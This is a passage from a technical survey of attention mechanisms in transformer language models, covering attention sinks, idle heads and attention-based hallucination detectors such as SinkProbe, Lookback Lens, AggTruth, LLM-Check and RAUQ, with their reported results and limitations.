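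Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured a token's contribution by the length, or norm, of its weighted vector:

$$\lVert p_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ multiplied by the matrix that maps the head's output back to the size of the hidden state. In BERT, the standard deviation of the length of $f(x_j)$ averaged 22% of the mean length. In the head with the most variation, the length ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

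These differences partly cancel the attention weights. Clark and colleagues had found that BERT's heads put large weights on the separator token between passages, yet changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues offer an explanation. The more weight a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so its contribution stayed small. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also reduced the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight, so a statistic computed from weights alone would miss this effect.

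Vector lengths also gave more accurate word alignments than attention weights in a translation model. Kobayashi and colleagues used a German-to-English model's attention to match each English word with its German source word. At the best layer, picking the source word with the largest weight gave an alignment error rate of 29.8%, and picking the one with the longest weighted vector gave 25.0%. Length still only approximates a word's contribution to the head's output, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them.

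### Attention sinks and idle heads

Attention sinks, which attract weight whatever their content, are very common in language models. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of its attention on average. By this criterion, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B and 92% of those in LLaMA2-7B had one. When random tokens replaced the sentences, the figures were still 91% and 90%. In Llama 3.1 405B, the start marker takes almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

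The first token is the most common sink but not the only one. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes weaker sinks that form mainly in the middle layers and may last for only some of the later layers. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that the sinks in the translation model NLLB-200 are language tags and punctuation marks.

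One explanation for sinks is that the softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. The surplus weight has to go somewhere, and the first token is available to every later token. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which gives it high scores, while its value vector is much shorter than average. When they trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a sigmoid in place of the softmax, so that the weights no longer had to sum to 1, no sinks appeared.

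Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help a model keep its tokens' vectors distinct. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the vectors can become too similar to tell apart. A head that puts most of its attention on a sink mixes very little. In Gemma 7B, they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and traced the effect on the other tokens' vectors. The change spread much further when they had removed the start marker. Removing the marker may also make the prompt unlike the model's training data, so the test doesn't completely isolate the sink's effect. This account is compatible with the softmax explanation, since the softmax can create the need for a sink and the model can also benefit from having one.

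Researchers know less about how a token becomes a sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) shows that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token jumps at about the second layer, where the norm of that token's hidden state also jumps. But *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) argues that no single mechanism explains sinks in all architectures, because each component of the GPT-2 mechanism is missing from some model that still has sinks.

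A head can have a high peak even when it is idle. Barbero and colleagues found that a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. The peak is high in both cases, but in their example the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start marker the smallest, so the head is working in the first case and idle in the second. Whether a head is idle can also depend on the kind of text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) identifies a head in Llama-2-7B that is active on GitHub samples and dormant on Wikipedia.

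Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of spotting idle heads, including low entropy and a high average weight on the first token, in 14 models. They then set the selected heads' outputs to zero while the models took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. The best criterion in 8 of the 14 models was the length of a head's output vector relative to those of other heads in its layer. Looking only for a first-token sink missed idle heads that made up more than 7% of all heads. This was partly because a head can spread its attention over several tokens that all have tiny value vectors, so an idle head's attention may look sharp or diffuse.

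Some sinks do carry information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, separate sinks with negligible value vectors, which let a head do nothing, from "broadcast" sinks, which have value vectors of normal size and send the same information to many tokens. In the image model DINOv2, they found the first kind mostly in early and middle layers and the broadcast kind mostly in deeper ones. Their evidence comes from small artificial tasks and vision models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) finds that Gemma-4, which takes images as well as text, has image sinks with value vectors of normal size that dominate the output of their layers.

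### How a sink changes the statistics

In a variant of the earlier example, the head that attended evenly to 900 context tokens and 100 answer tokens now puts 0.6 or 0.8 of its attention on the first token and divides the rest equally among the other 999.

| Statistic | Even attention | 0.6 on the first token | 0.8 on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
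| Effective support | 1,000 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Prefix ratio | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

When a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over the others, its statistics suggest that it combines about three tokens and favours the context, but it has not singled out any content. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is approximately 0.4 times the average of the other value vectors.

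When the sink's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the head takes half as much from every other token, including the rest of the source. The prefix ratio and the lookback ratio both go up anyway, because the sink's weight counts towards them. A higher ratio therefore doesn't show what the head was doing, or that the model relied more on its source. A probe can still use the ratios, since it learns from labelled examples whether a high value in a particular head goes with errors.

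Leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 restores a prefix ratio of 0.90 and a lookback ratio of 0.50 in both cases. This also discards the amount of attention on the sink, which may help to predict errors, so a detector can keep that amount as a separate feature. Sinks at other positions would still distort the rescaled ratios.

### SinkProbe

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector from the sinks themselves. Their method, SinkProbe, uses the sink score of Gu and colleagues, which is the average weight that token $j$ receives from itself and all later tokens in a text of $T$ tokens:

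$$s_j = \frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T} p_{ij}$$

(Binkowski and colleagues divide by $T-j$ instead, which makes a noticeable difference only near the end of the text.) Peak, spread and the ratios each summarise one query token's row, while the sink score averages the weights one key token receives across many rows. If "Oslo" received weights of 1.00, 0.80, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50 in the five rows of the earlier example, its score would be 0.70. "Rained" appears only in its own row, so its score would be 0.18. For tokens near the end, the average covers few rows, so one large weight can produce a high score.

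SinkProbe sorts each head's scores, keeps the $k$ largest and passes them to a logistic regression. Sorting discards the tokens' positions, so the features measure how concentrated attention is but not where it falls.

Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe on four models: Llama 3.2 3B, Phi 3.5 (4B), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo (12B). GPT-4.1 compared the models' answers with reference answers, except on GSM8K, where a program checked them. The labels therefore mostly mark wrong answers rather than claims unsupported by a source. Each range below covers the four models, and the last column uses, for each model, the best of six other attention-based detectors.

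| Dataset | Task | SinkProbe AUROC | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school maths problems | 0.81–0.85 | 0.83–0.85 |
| UMWP | maths problems, some unanswerable | 0.76–0.90 | 0.81–0.88 |
| TriviaQA | trivia | 0.84–0.88 | 0.83–0.87 |
| NQ-Open | factual questions | 0.76–0.82 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SQuADv2 | reading comprehension | 0.76–0.80 | 0.77–0.79 |
| HaluEvalQA | questions that target hallucination | 0.85–0.89 | 0.84–0.88 |
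| TruthfulQA | questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.76–0.82 | 0.77–0.81 |

SinkProbe had the highest score in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Most of its leads were around 0.01 AUROC, often smaller than the variation between test folds. Binkowski and colleagues also report SinkProbe's result at the best of nine values of $k$ for each combination. Two rival detectors were tuned the same way, but Lookback Lens, Chuang and colleagues' detector, has no $k$ to tune. The results are good evidence that sink scores predict wrong answers, but weaker evidence that they do so better than other attention features.

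### Do earlier detectors measure sinks indirectly?

Binkowski and colleagues argue that several earlier detectors work because they detect attention sinks. The connection is exact for one detector, which treats attention as a graph and computes the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian. Because of the causal mask, each eigenvalue equals a token's sink score minus its attention weight on itself.

The other detectors depend less directly on sinks. The LLM-Check score is based on how much attention tokens give themselves, so a strong sink lowers it, but so does attention to any other token. MTopDiv, another graph method, links the answer's tokens to one another and to the prompt by the shortest available connections. It treats a larger attention weight as a shorter distance, so these connections are likely to include sinks.

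The lookback ratio has no algebraic relation to the sink score, but the two influence each other because weight on a sink leaves less for other tokens. The effect depends on where the sink is. A sink in the answer lowers the lookback ratio of Chuang and colleagues, and a sink in the prompt raises it. Binkowski and colleagues put the answer in the numerator, so they describe the opposite changes. They associate sinks in the answer with hallucination, because these sinks are a sign that the model is attending to its own words. They don't treat a sink in the prompt as a sign of safety, because the head can concentrate on a few prompt tokens and neglect the rest.

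In Llama 3.2 3B, the token with the highest sink score was almost always in the prompt, and was usually the start marker. The second-highest was also usually in the prompt. From the third on, sinks were increasingly likely to be in the answer, especially on GSM8K, where the answers contain step-by-step solutions. Accuracy rose markedly as $k$ went from 2 to 5, the range in which answer sinks become common. This fits the idea that answer sinks matter, though sorting prevents the probe from distinguishing them from prompt sinks. The top-ranked tokens in both the prompt and the answer were mostly special markers, spaces, punctuation and answer-format labels, with few content words.

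### What SinkProbe finds about value vectors

Binkowski and colleagues also say, based on indirect evidence, that their classifier, SinkProbe, relies mainly on sinks with large value vectors. If so, it detects sinks that change the model's computation rather than inactive heads.

They first trained a probe with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. The probe kept 1% to 4% of the features, for example 38 of 6,720 for Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, and relied most on the middle and final layers. They then measured the length of the attention output vector at the tokens the probe treated as important, and compared hallucinated with correct answers layer by layer. For Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K and NQ-Open, the differences were largest in the middle layers, where the probe's weights were also largest. In some other layers, the differences did not match the probe's weights.

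The length of the attention output depends on the attention weights and on the sizes and directions of the value vectors, so we can't infer from a longer output that a particular sink had a large value vector. The comparison also covers only one model and two datasets. Recording the value vector of each sink the probe selects would be a more direct test.

An idle sink could also be informative. Binkowski and colleagues report that the leading sink, often the start marker, gives a strong signal by itself, and Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector is small. The weight on such a token shows how little the head takes from the rest of the text, and this could differ between right and wrong answers even if the token adds nothing to the output.

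### Prediction and cause

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights can't be taken as the reasons for a prediction, because very different attention distributions can lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded that year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model and not just its attention weights.

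Both can have a point. Suppose "rain" and "rainfall" have identical value vectors. Moving weight from one to the other leaves the head's output unchanged, so a large weight on "rain" doesn't show that the output depended on that word. But the weights still correctly record how the head computed this particular output, and they can be used for that purpose, preferably together with the value vectors.

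A detector only needs attention weights that differ between right and wrong answers on new examples, whether or not a large weight means that information was read. The weights can differ for reasons unrelated to the cause of the error. For example, difficult questions might lead to both more attention on sinks and more mistakes. Sink scores would then predict the mistakes, but reducing attention to the sinks wouldn't prevent them. Binkowski and colleagues describe their signal as correlational and propose interventions as the next step.

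In vision models, an attention sink with an empty value vector can still affect the final representations. When Fesser and colleagues set the value vectors of idle sinks to zero, these representations hardly changed. When they removed the attention to those sinks, the representations changed considerably. The sink contributes nothing itself, but it holds attention that would otherwise go to other tokens. They measured changes in representations, so their results don't show whether such changes would cause or correct errors.

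Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, measured the effect on errors by editing the outputs of selected heads. They had a model solve the same problem up to eight times and kept problems with at least one right and one wrong solution. For each head, they found the directions in which its output differed most between right and wrong solutions. While the model worked on new problems, they checked the selected heads at every token. If a head's output had moved too far in one of these directions, they removed some or all of that component before the output reached the rest of the model.

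For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 47.8% | 53.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | 56.2% | 57.4% |

The gain on MATH-500 is 26 more correct answers out of 500. Two methods that apply a fixed correction, whether or not anything has gone wrong, reached 49.8% and 50.6% on the same benchmark. The gains on GSM8K and MBPP are small enough that they could be due to chance.

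This is evidence that what some heads write into the hidden state contributes to errors and that changing it can prevent some of them. It doesn't show that the attention weights caused the errors. Li and colleagues left the edited heads' attention weights unchanged and changed only the weighted sum of the value vectors, so the errors could have come from where a head attended or from what the value vectors contained.

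## Does attention to the source or to the model's own words reveal unsupported answers?

A model that invents a detail may have attended less to its source and more to its own earlier words. Chuang and colleagues built a detector, Lookback Lens, on this idea in 2024, and later studies use it as a baseline. It worked well in their tests but less well when another group retrained it. Other detectors use only a token's attention to itself or to the token just before it. They need little or no labelled data, but what they measure has little to do with the source.

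### Lookback Lens

Chuang and colleagues train their probe on stretches of labelled answers, defined either by the passages that GPT-4o marked or by windows of eight tokens. The probe takes one lookback ratio per head as input. Each marked passage is either entirely supported or entirely hallucinated, while a window counts as hallucinated if any part of it is. Windows are the more realistic test, because in practice nobody knows in advance where an error begins.

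The table compares the AUROC of Lookback Lens with that of a probe trained on hidden states from the 28th layer of the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Trained on | Tested on | Lookback Lens, marked passages | Hidden states, marked passages | Lookback Lens, windows | Hidden states, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Summaries | Summaries | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
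| Questions | Summaries | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Summaries | Questions | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

On windows, the hidden-state probe is clearly better when the task stays the same, and Lookback Lens is better when the task changes. But Lookback Lens then has an AUROC of 0.66, so it ranks about a third of pairs of supported and unsupported windows in the wrong order. Chuang and colleagues also tested an entailment model, trained on about 731,000 examples to predict whether one text follows from another. Its AUROC was 0.57 on windows from summaries and 0.62 on windows from answers to questions.

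The trained probe doesn't treat a low ratio as a warning sign in every head. It gives some heads negative weights, so that more attention to the model's own words counts as evidence that a passage is supported. Chuang and colleagues retrained the probe on subsets of heads and tested it on the task it hadn't seen:

| Heads used | Questions to summaries | Summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
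| 100 largest weights of either sign | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 100 most positive weights | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 100 most negative weights | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The heads with negative weights are almost as informative as those with positive ones. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the negatively weighted heads keep the text consistent with what the model has already written. Attention to the model's own words can also draw on the source indirectly, since the hidden state of an earlier answer token may already hold information from the source. However, the heads' ratios are likely to be correlated, so a negative weight could just offset part of what other heads contribute.

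Chuang and colleagues tested whether the probe works on another model, Llama-2-13B-Chat, which has 1,600 heads. They ran both models over the same texts and fitted a linear regression to predict the smaller model's 1,024 ratios from the larger model's 1,600. The old probe could then use the predicted ratios without retraining. On marked passages from question answering, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained directly on the larger model. When the task changed as well, it scored 0.74 on summaries and 0.78 on questions. The method saves labelling but still requires running both models on the same texts.

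### Using the detector to choose the text

Chuang and colleagues also used Lookback Lens to steer generation. The model writes eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each, the probe scores each candidate's attention, and the model continues from the highest-scoring one. They trained the probe on CNN/Daily Mail summaries and tested it on 1,000 articles from XSum, another news dataset. GPT-4o judged 49.0% of the summaries correct without steering and 58.6% with it. The number of hallucinated summaries fell from 510 to 414, a drop of 18.8%, or the often-quoted 9.6 percentage points.

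The extra chances from sampling eight candidates don't explain the gain on their own, because probes trained on hidden states chose from candidates sampled the same way and reached only 47.5% to 48.9%. The entailment model, which was trained on far more data, reached 59.0%, about the same as Lookback Lens. On questions with supplied documents, Lookback Lens raised accuracy from 71.2% to 74.2%, but the hidden-state probes did nearly as well (73.0% to 73.9%).

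The gain on XSum was 3.2 points with the larger model and the transferred probe. The procedure can't correct an error if all eight candidates contain it. It also leaves the model's attention unchanged, so the experiment shows that the ratios help identify better text, but not that low attention to the source caused the errors.

### Attention to the passage alone

The context in Lookback Lens is the entire prompt, including the instructions and the question. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, count only attention to the supplied passage. If a head puts 0.45 of its attention on the instructions and question, 0.30 on the passage and 0.25 on the answer, its prefix ratio is 0.75, but its passage share is 0.30. They compare four ways of turning a head's attention to the passage into one number per answer token:

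- The sum is the share of attention on the passage.
- The entropy reflects how widely the head spreads its attention over the passage. The attention that falls elsewhere counts as one extra entry, so that the weights still sum to 1.
- The cosine similarity compares the head with every other head in its layer and averages the results. Matys and colleagues expected heads to become more alike when the model has no clear focus.
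- The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how far the head's attention is from the average for its layer.

Like Chuang and colleagues, they average each number over windows of eight tokens and train a logistic regression. However, they describe a token by its own row of attention rather than the row that generated it. They reason that the generating row is the same whichever token the model selects. Because the passage's share of attention tends to fall as the answer grows, they also propose adding the passage's share of the total length as a feature.

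The table gives AUROC for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Natural Questions and HotpotQA are question-answering datasets, and the other two contain news articles to summarise. The last column shows the sum without head selection.

| Trained on | Tested on | Lookback Lens, retrained | AggTruth sum, selected heads | AggTruth sum, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
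| Natural Questions | XSum | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Natural Questions | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | HotpotQA | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Natural Questions | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

When Matys and colleagues trained Lookback Lens on summaries and tested it on questions, it was barely better than chance, whereas Chuang and colleagues had reported 0.66 for the same transfer. The classifiers Chuang and colleagues released did even worse, at 0.51. Matys and colleagues suggest that counting the whole prompt makes the ratio sensitive to changes in the instructions. The labels may also differ between the studies, since GPT-4o judged 74.4% of Llama-2's CNN/Daily Mail summaries truthful in Matys and colleagues' study but only 49.6% in the earlier one. A human expert's agreement with GPT-4o on 75 samples gave a Cohen's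 kappa of 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so the labels contain some noise.

AggTruth scores higher than Lookback Lens with or without head selection when trained on summaries and tested on questions, but it needs head selection to do so when trained on questions and tested on XSum. Matys and colleagues tried several selection rules, such as keeping only heads whose weights in the logistic regression were larger than that of a feature made of random numbers. They report the rule that did best across the test sets, so the scores with selected heads are somewhat optimistic. The best results generally used about half the heads or more, although 10% to 20% was sometimes enough.

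The Jensen–Shannon distance worked best overall for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and the sum worked best for Gemma-2-9B. Hidden-state probes were sometimes better but less reliable. With Gemma and training on summaries, a last-layer probe scored 0.32 on HotpotQA, well below chance, while the sum scored 0.75. Matys and colleagues recommend the sum as the default because it is simple and stable.

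*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) divides the prompt into several segments and calculates each segment's share of attention, which avoids choosing between the passage and the whole prompt. It then keeps the heads whose share distributions differ most between positive and negative training examples. This reduces the number of features without lowering the detector's accuracy.

### When attention to the source is misleading

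A model can attend to the right sentence and still misreport it, because later layers also affect which token it produces. In the example of The Lark, the model could attend to Sunday's closing time and still write the wrong hour. Attention to the source would be high, so a detector that relies on it would miss the error.

Conversely, low attention to the source could trigger a false alarm when the answer is supported. A model asked to name the capital of France may answer from memory, with little attention to the supplied document, but the answer still counts as supported if the document mentions Paris.

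Researchers can test whether a model is using a document or recalling its training by giving it documents that contradict what it learned, so that it can give a supported answer only by using them. Chuang and colleagues instead used naturally generated answers, to cover more kinds of error. Their results are therefore more relevant to ordinary use, but their AUROC doesn't measure how many errors came from neglecting the source and how many from misreading it.

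Tests on artificial errors can also overstate how well detectors work. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors of various kinds on four benchmarks with supplied sources. The detectors did much better on HaluEval, which contains deliberately produced errors, than on the three benchmarks with natural model errors. On the paper's own benchmark, F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower for contexts over 5,000 characters than for short ones. Attention-based detection couldn't process 14% to 22% of the responses because the contexts were too long. Matys and colleagues limited their data to 4,096 tokens, so their results don't cover long documents.

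### A token's weight on itself

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, wanted a score that needs no training. Their attention score is based on the log-determinant of a head's attention matrix, which is the sum of the logarithms of the tokens' weights on themselves. A text of three tokens shows why:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.3 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

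Because of the zeros above the diagonal, expanding the determinant along the first row leaves only one term, 1 times the determinant of the lower-right block:

$$\det A = 1 \times (0.4 \times 0.2 - 0 \times 0.3) = 0.08$$

The result is the product of the diagonal entries, and the same step works for a matrix of any size. The logarithm of 0.08 is −2.53, or −0.84 per token, and LLM-Check combines these averages across the heads in a layer. The entries below the diagonal have no separate effect. If the third token's attention weight of 0.5 moved from a source token to an answer token, the score would stay the same, so it can't show whether the model is attending to its source.

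Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't remove the effect of length. If a head attends evenly to every visible token, the diagonal entries are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their mean logarithm is −1.51 for a text of 10 tokens and −5.91 for 1,000. A longer text therefore gets a lower score even though the head attends in the same way.

Sriramanan and colleagues tested the score on FAVA-Annotation, a set of passages in which people labelled hallucinations, with no source text supplied. With attention from layer 21 of Llama-2-7B, the score reached an AUROC of 0.72, while their measures based on output probabilities reached 0.53 to 0.57. The score has no trained weights, but results varied considerably between layers, so choosing a good layer requires some labelled data.

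With a source, the score did worse. On summaries from RAGTruth, a dataset with human labels for unsupported passages, its AUROC was 0.54 for Llama-2-7B's own text and 0.58 when Llama-2-7B read summaries by other models, so some of the signal may come from the text itself. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an AUROC above 0.80 on RAGTruth with the same model, using a detector trained on features extracted from the model's internal activations. The gap is large, though the two studies may not have used the same part of RAGTruth.

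The score is also weak on ordinary questions. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) reports values between 0.49 and 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B on six question-answering datasets. The better version of a probe trained on log-determinants scored at least 0.75 on all six. The diagonal weights are therefore informative, but adding them up with equal importance loses much of the information.

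### Which way does the score point?

To use a detector without training it, we need to know in advance whether errors raise or lower its score. Studies disagree about this. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats low attention of tokens to themselves as a possible sign of hallucination, while *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) associates hallucination with high scores.

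Yeats and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prepared answers about multiplication, the dates of historical events and the number of times a word appears in a list. Each answer repeated the question and then gave a number. They altered the answers in several ways and measured how well a high score picked out the altered ones, using the best layer each time:

| Alteration | AUROC, all subjects together |
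|---|---|
| The number is far from the correct one | 0.60 |
| The answer is to a different question | 0.96 |
| The answer stops early | 0.83 |
| The answer repeats itself with conflicting numbers | 0.08 |

The score detects irrelevant answers very well, probably because of how the experiment was designed. When an answer repeats the question in the prompt, its tokens can attend to the earlier copy. When it repeats a different question, there is no earlier copy, so its tokens may attend more to themselves. The result is therefore only weak evidence about whether the score can detect answers that are on topic but wrong.

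Length could explain much of the last two results. Stopping early makes the text shorter, which tends to raise the score, and repetition makes it longer, which tends to lower it. When a sentence repeats, the model can also attend to the earlier copies. The value of 0.08 means the score separates conflicting answers from correct ones very well, but in the opposite direction from the one this detector assumes.

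For wrong numbers, the AUROC was 0.86 in multiplication, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting, but 0.60 when the subjects were mixed. Differences in typical scores between subjects obscured the smaller differences between right and wrong answers. Yeats and colleagues therefore compared each answer's score with the scores of six copies in which they had changed the number slightly. This raised the mixed AUROC for small errors from 0.55 to 0.89. The correction requires scoring six more texts per answer and finding the part to change, which is much easier for a number than for a claim in a summary.

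### The weight on the preceding token

In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) start from drops in individual heads' attention to the preceding token. They asked Llama-3.1 8B what Henry VIII is holding in his portrait. The reference answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model wrote "falcon". One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where this attention dropped sharply. They found similar drops in other models and in summaries and translations.

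Most heads don't show this pattern, and averaging over all of them largely hides it. Their method, RAUQ, therefore selects one head per layer, the one with the highest average weight on the preceding token in the answer under test. It combines this weight with the probability that the model gave each token:

$$c_i = \alpha P_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}, \qquad c_1 = P_1$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence in token $i$, $P_i$ is its probability, $a_i$ is the selected head's weight on the preceding token, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Low confidence in one token carries over to the next, so a token can't get high confidence just because it fits well after an earlier mistake.

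Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. If the attention weight at the second token is 0.7, its confidence is 0.66. At the third token, a weight of 0.7 gives a confidence of 0.53 and a weight of 0.2 gives 0.27, although the token's probability is the same. RAUQ averages the negative logarithms of these confidences over the answer, which gives 0.38 if the third token's weight is 0.7 and 0.61 if it is 0.2. It then takes the highest average from the middle third of the layers.

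Vazhentsev and colleagues tested nine models, with 360 million to 70 billion parameters, on 12 datasets of questions, summaries and translations. They mainly used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a system discards the most uncertain ones. Random discarding scores about 0 and ideal discarding scores 1. The results for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over the 12 datasets, show what each part of the method adds:

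| Method | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| LLM-Check attention score | 0.069 |
| The same, answer tokens only | 0.101 |
| The same, answer tokens only and selected heads | 0.144 |
| RAUQ | 0.413 |

Most of the improvement comes from the last step, which adds token probabilities and carries confidence forward. With $\alpha$ at 1, RAUQ ignores attention and is equivalent to perplexity, a standard measure based only on token probabilities. Values between 0.2 and 0.5 worked best on every dataset except MMLU, so attention helps. For models trained to follow instructions, however, Vazhentsev and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9, which gives attention much less weight. They also replace the token's probability with a measure based on the entropy of the model's predictions.

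RAUQ was generally the best or second-best method for each task, and it added only 0.3% to the running time. Its lead was sometimes small, such as 0.017 over perplexity on summaries with Gemma-2 9B. Supervised detectors did slightly better than RAUQ on data like their training data but much worse on average on other data. In a review of the TruthfulQA answers with the lowest uncertainty scores, most of the errors were common misconceptions, which a model can produce with high probabilities and no drop in attention.

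It isn't entirely clear how RAUQ's preceding-token weight relates to the one LLM-Check uses. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe both methods as using attention to the preceding token. This is correct if RAUQ takes the weight from the row that generates token $i$, because that row belongs to token $i-1$ and its weight on $i-1$ is a diagonal entry, as in LLM-Check. If RAUQ takes the weight from token $i$'s own row, as the software by Volodichev and colleagues does, it is the entry to the left of the diagonal. In the first case, RAUQ associates errors with one change in this kind of weight and Yeats and colleagues associate them with the opposite change, though RAUQ uses only selected heads.

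Neither weight measures use of the source. The preceding token is part of the answer except at the start, so when attention to it drops, the head may be attending more to the source, to an attention sink or to an earlier part of the answer. RAUQ's results are good evidence that the drop accompanies poor answers. But the scores mostly measure answer quality against a reference, so the results don't show that the drop identifies unsupported claims in particular.

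### Images as the source

Models that describe images treat parts of the image as tokens, so researchers can measure attention to an image as they do attention to a passage. In *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compute the summed visual attention ratio. They add up each head's attention to all image tokens, average these totals over the heads in each layer, and sum the averages over layers 5 to 18.

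Researchers had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 photographs and compared 4,397 mentions of real objects with 1,842 mentions of objects that weren't there. Real objects tended to have higher ratios, with an AUROC of up to 0.74. Position in the caption may account for part of this difference, because the image's share of attention tends to fall as the caption gets longer. If invented objects tend to appear later, their ratios would be lower.

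Correct and hallucinated answers also differed in where the heads attended. In the same photograph, the heads tended to attend to the same object when the model correctly named a bus, but to different objects when it hallucinated people. This scattered attention may have led the model to combine features that didn't belong together. The summed ratio can't detect the difference because it counts attention to any part of the image equally.

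Jiang and colleagues then changed the middle layers' attention to the image by combining information from different heads while the model was writing. Across three models, the average share of captions with an invented object fell by up to 24.1 percentage points. Because the experiment changed the attention itself, it is stronger evidence than the AUROC that attention to the image contributes to errors. But the change combined what different heads were attending to, so the result doesn't show whether the amount of attention or its location within the image mattered more.

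## Does diffuse attention reveal wrong answers?

Trivia and exam questions often come without a source text, so detectors can't judge those answers by attention to a source. Several use the sharpness of attention instead. Most of these assume that a head attends to a few relevant tokens when the model has learned the answer well, and spreads its attention widely when it hasn't. Some evidence supports this, but in some models and tasks attention is sharper for wrong answers than for right ones.

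### Why diffuse attention might signal an error

HeadEntropy, the detector that Ostmeier and colleagues designed, estimates how easily a head's attention would change if training continued. A training update changes a head's scores, and the softmax turns the new scores into new weights. For a row with scores $s_j$ and weights $p_j$, differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial s_j} = p_j(1-p_j), \qquad \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial s_k} = -p_j p_k \quad (k \neq j)$$

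A weight of 0.5 responds most to a change in its own score, and a weight near 0 or 1 hardly responds at all. The matrix of all these derivatives is the Jacobian $J$ of the softmax, and its trace is the sum of its diagonal entries:

$$\mathrm{tr}(J) = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j) = \sum_j p_j - \sum_j p_j^2 = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

For the "rained" row, the trace is 1 − 0.325 = 0.675. The trace is 0 when one token has all the weight, and it approaches 1 when a head spreads its attention evenly over many tokens. It depends only on the attention weights, so computing it requires no further training or access to the training data.

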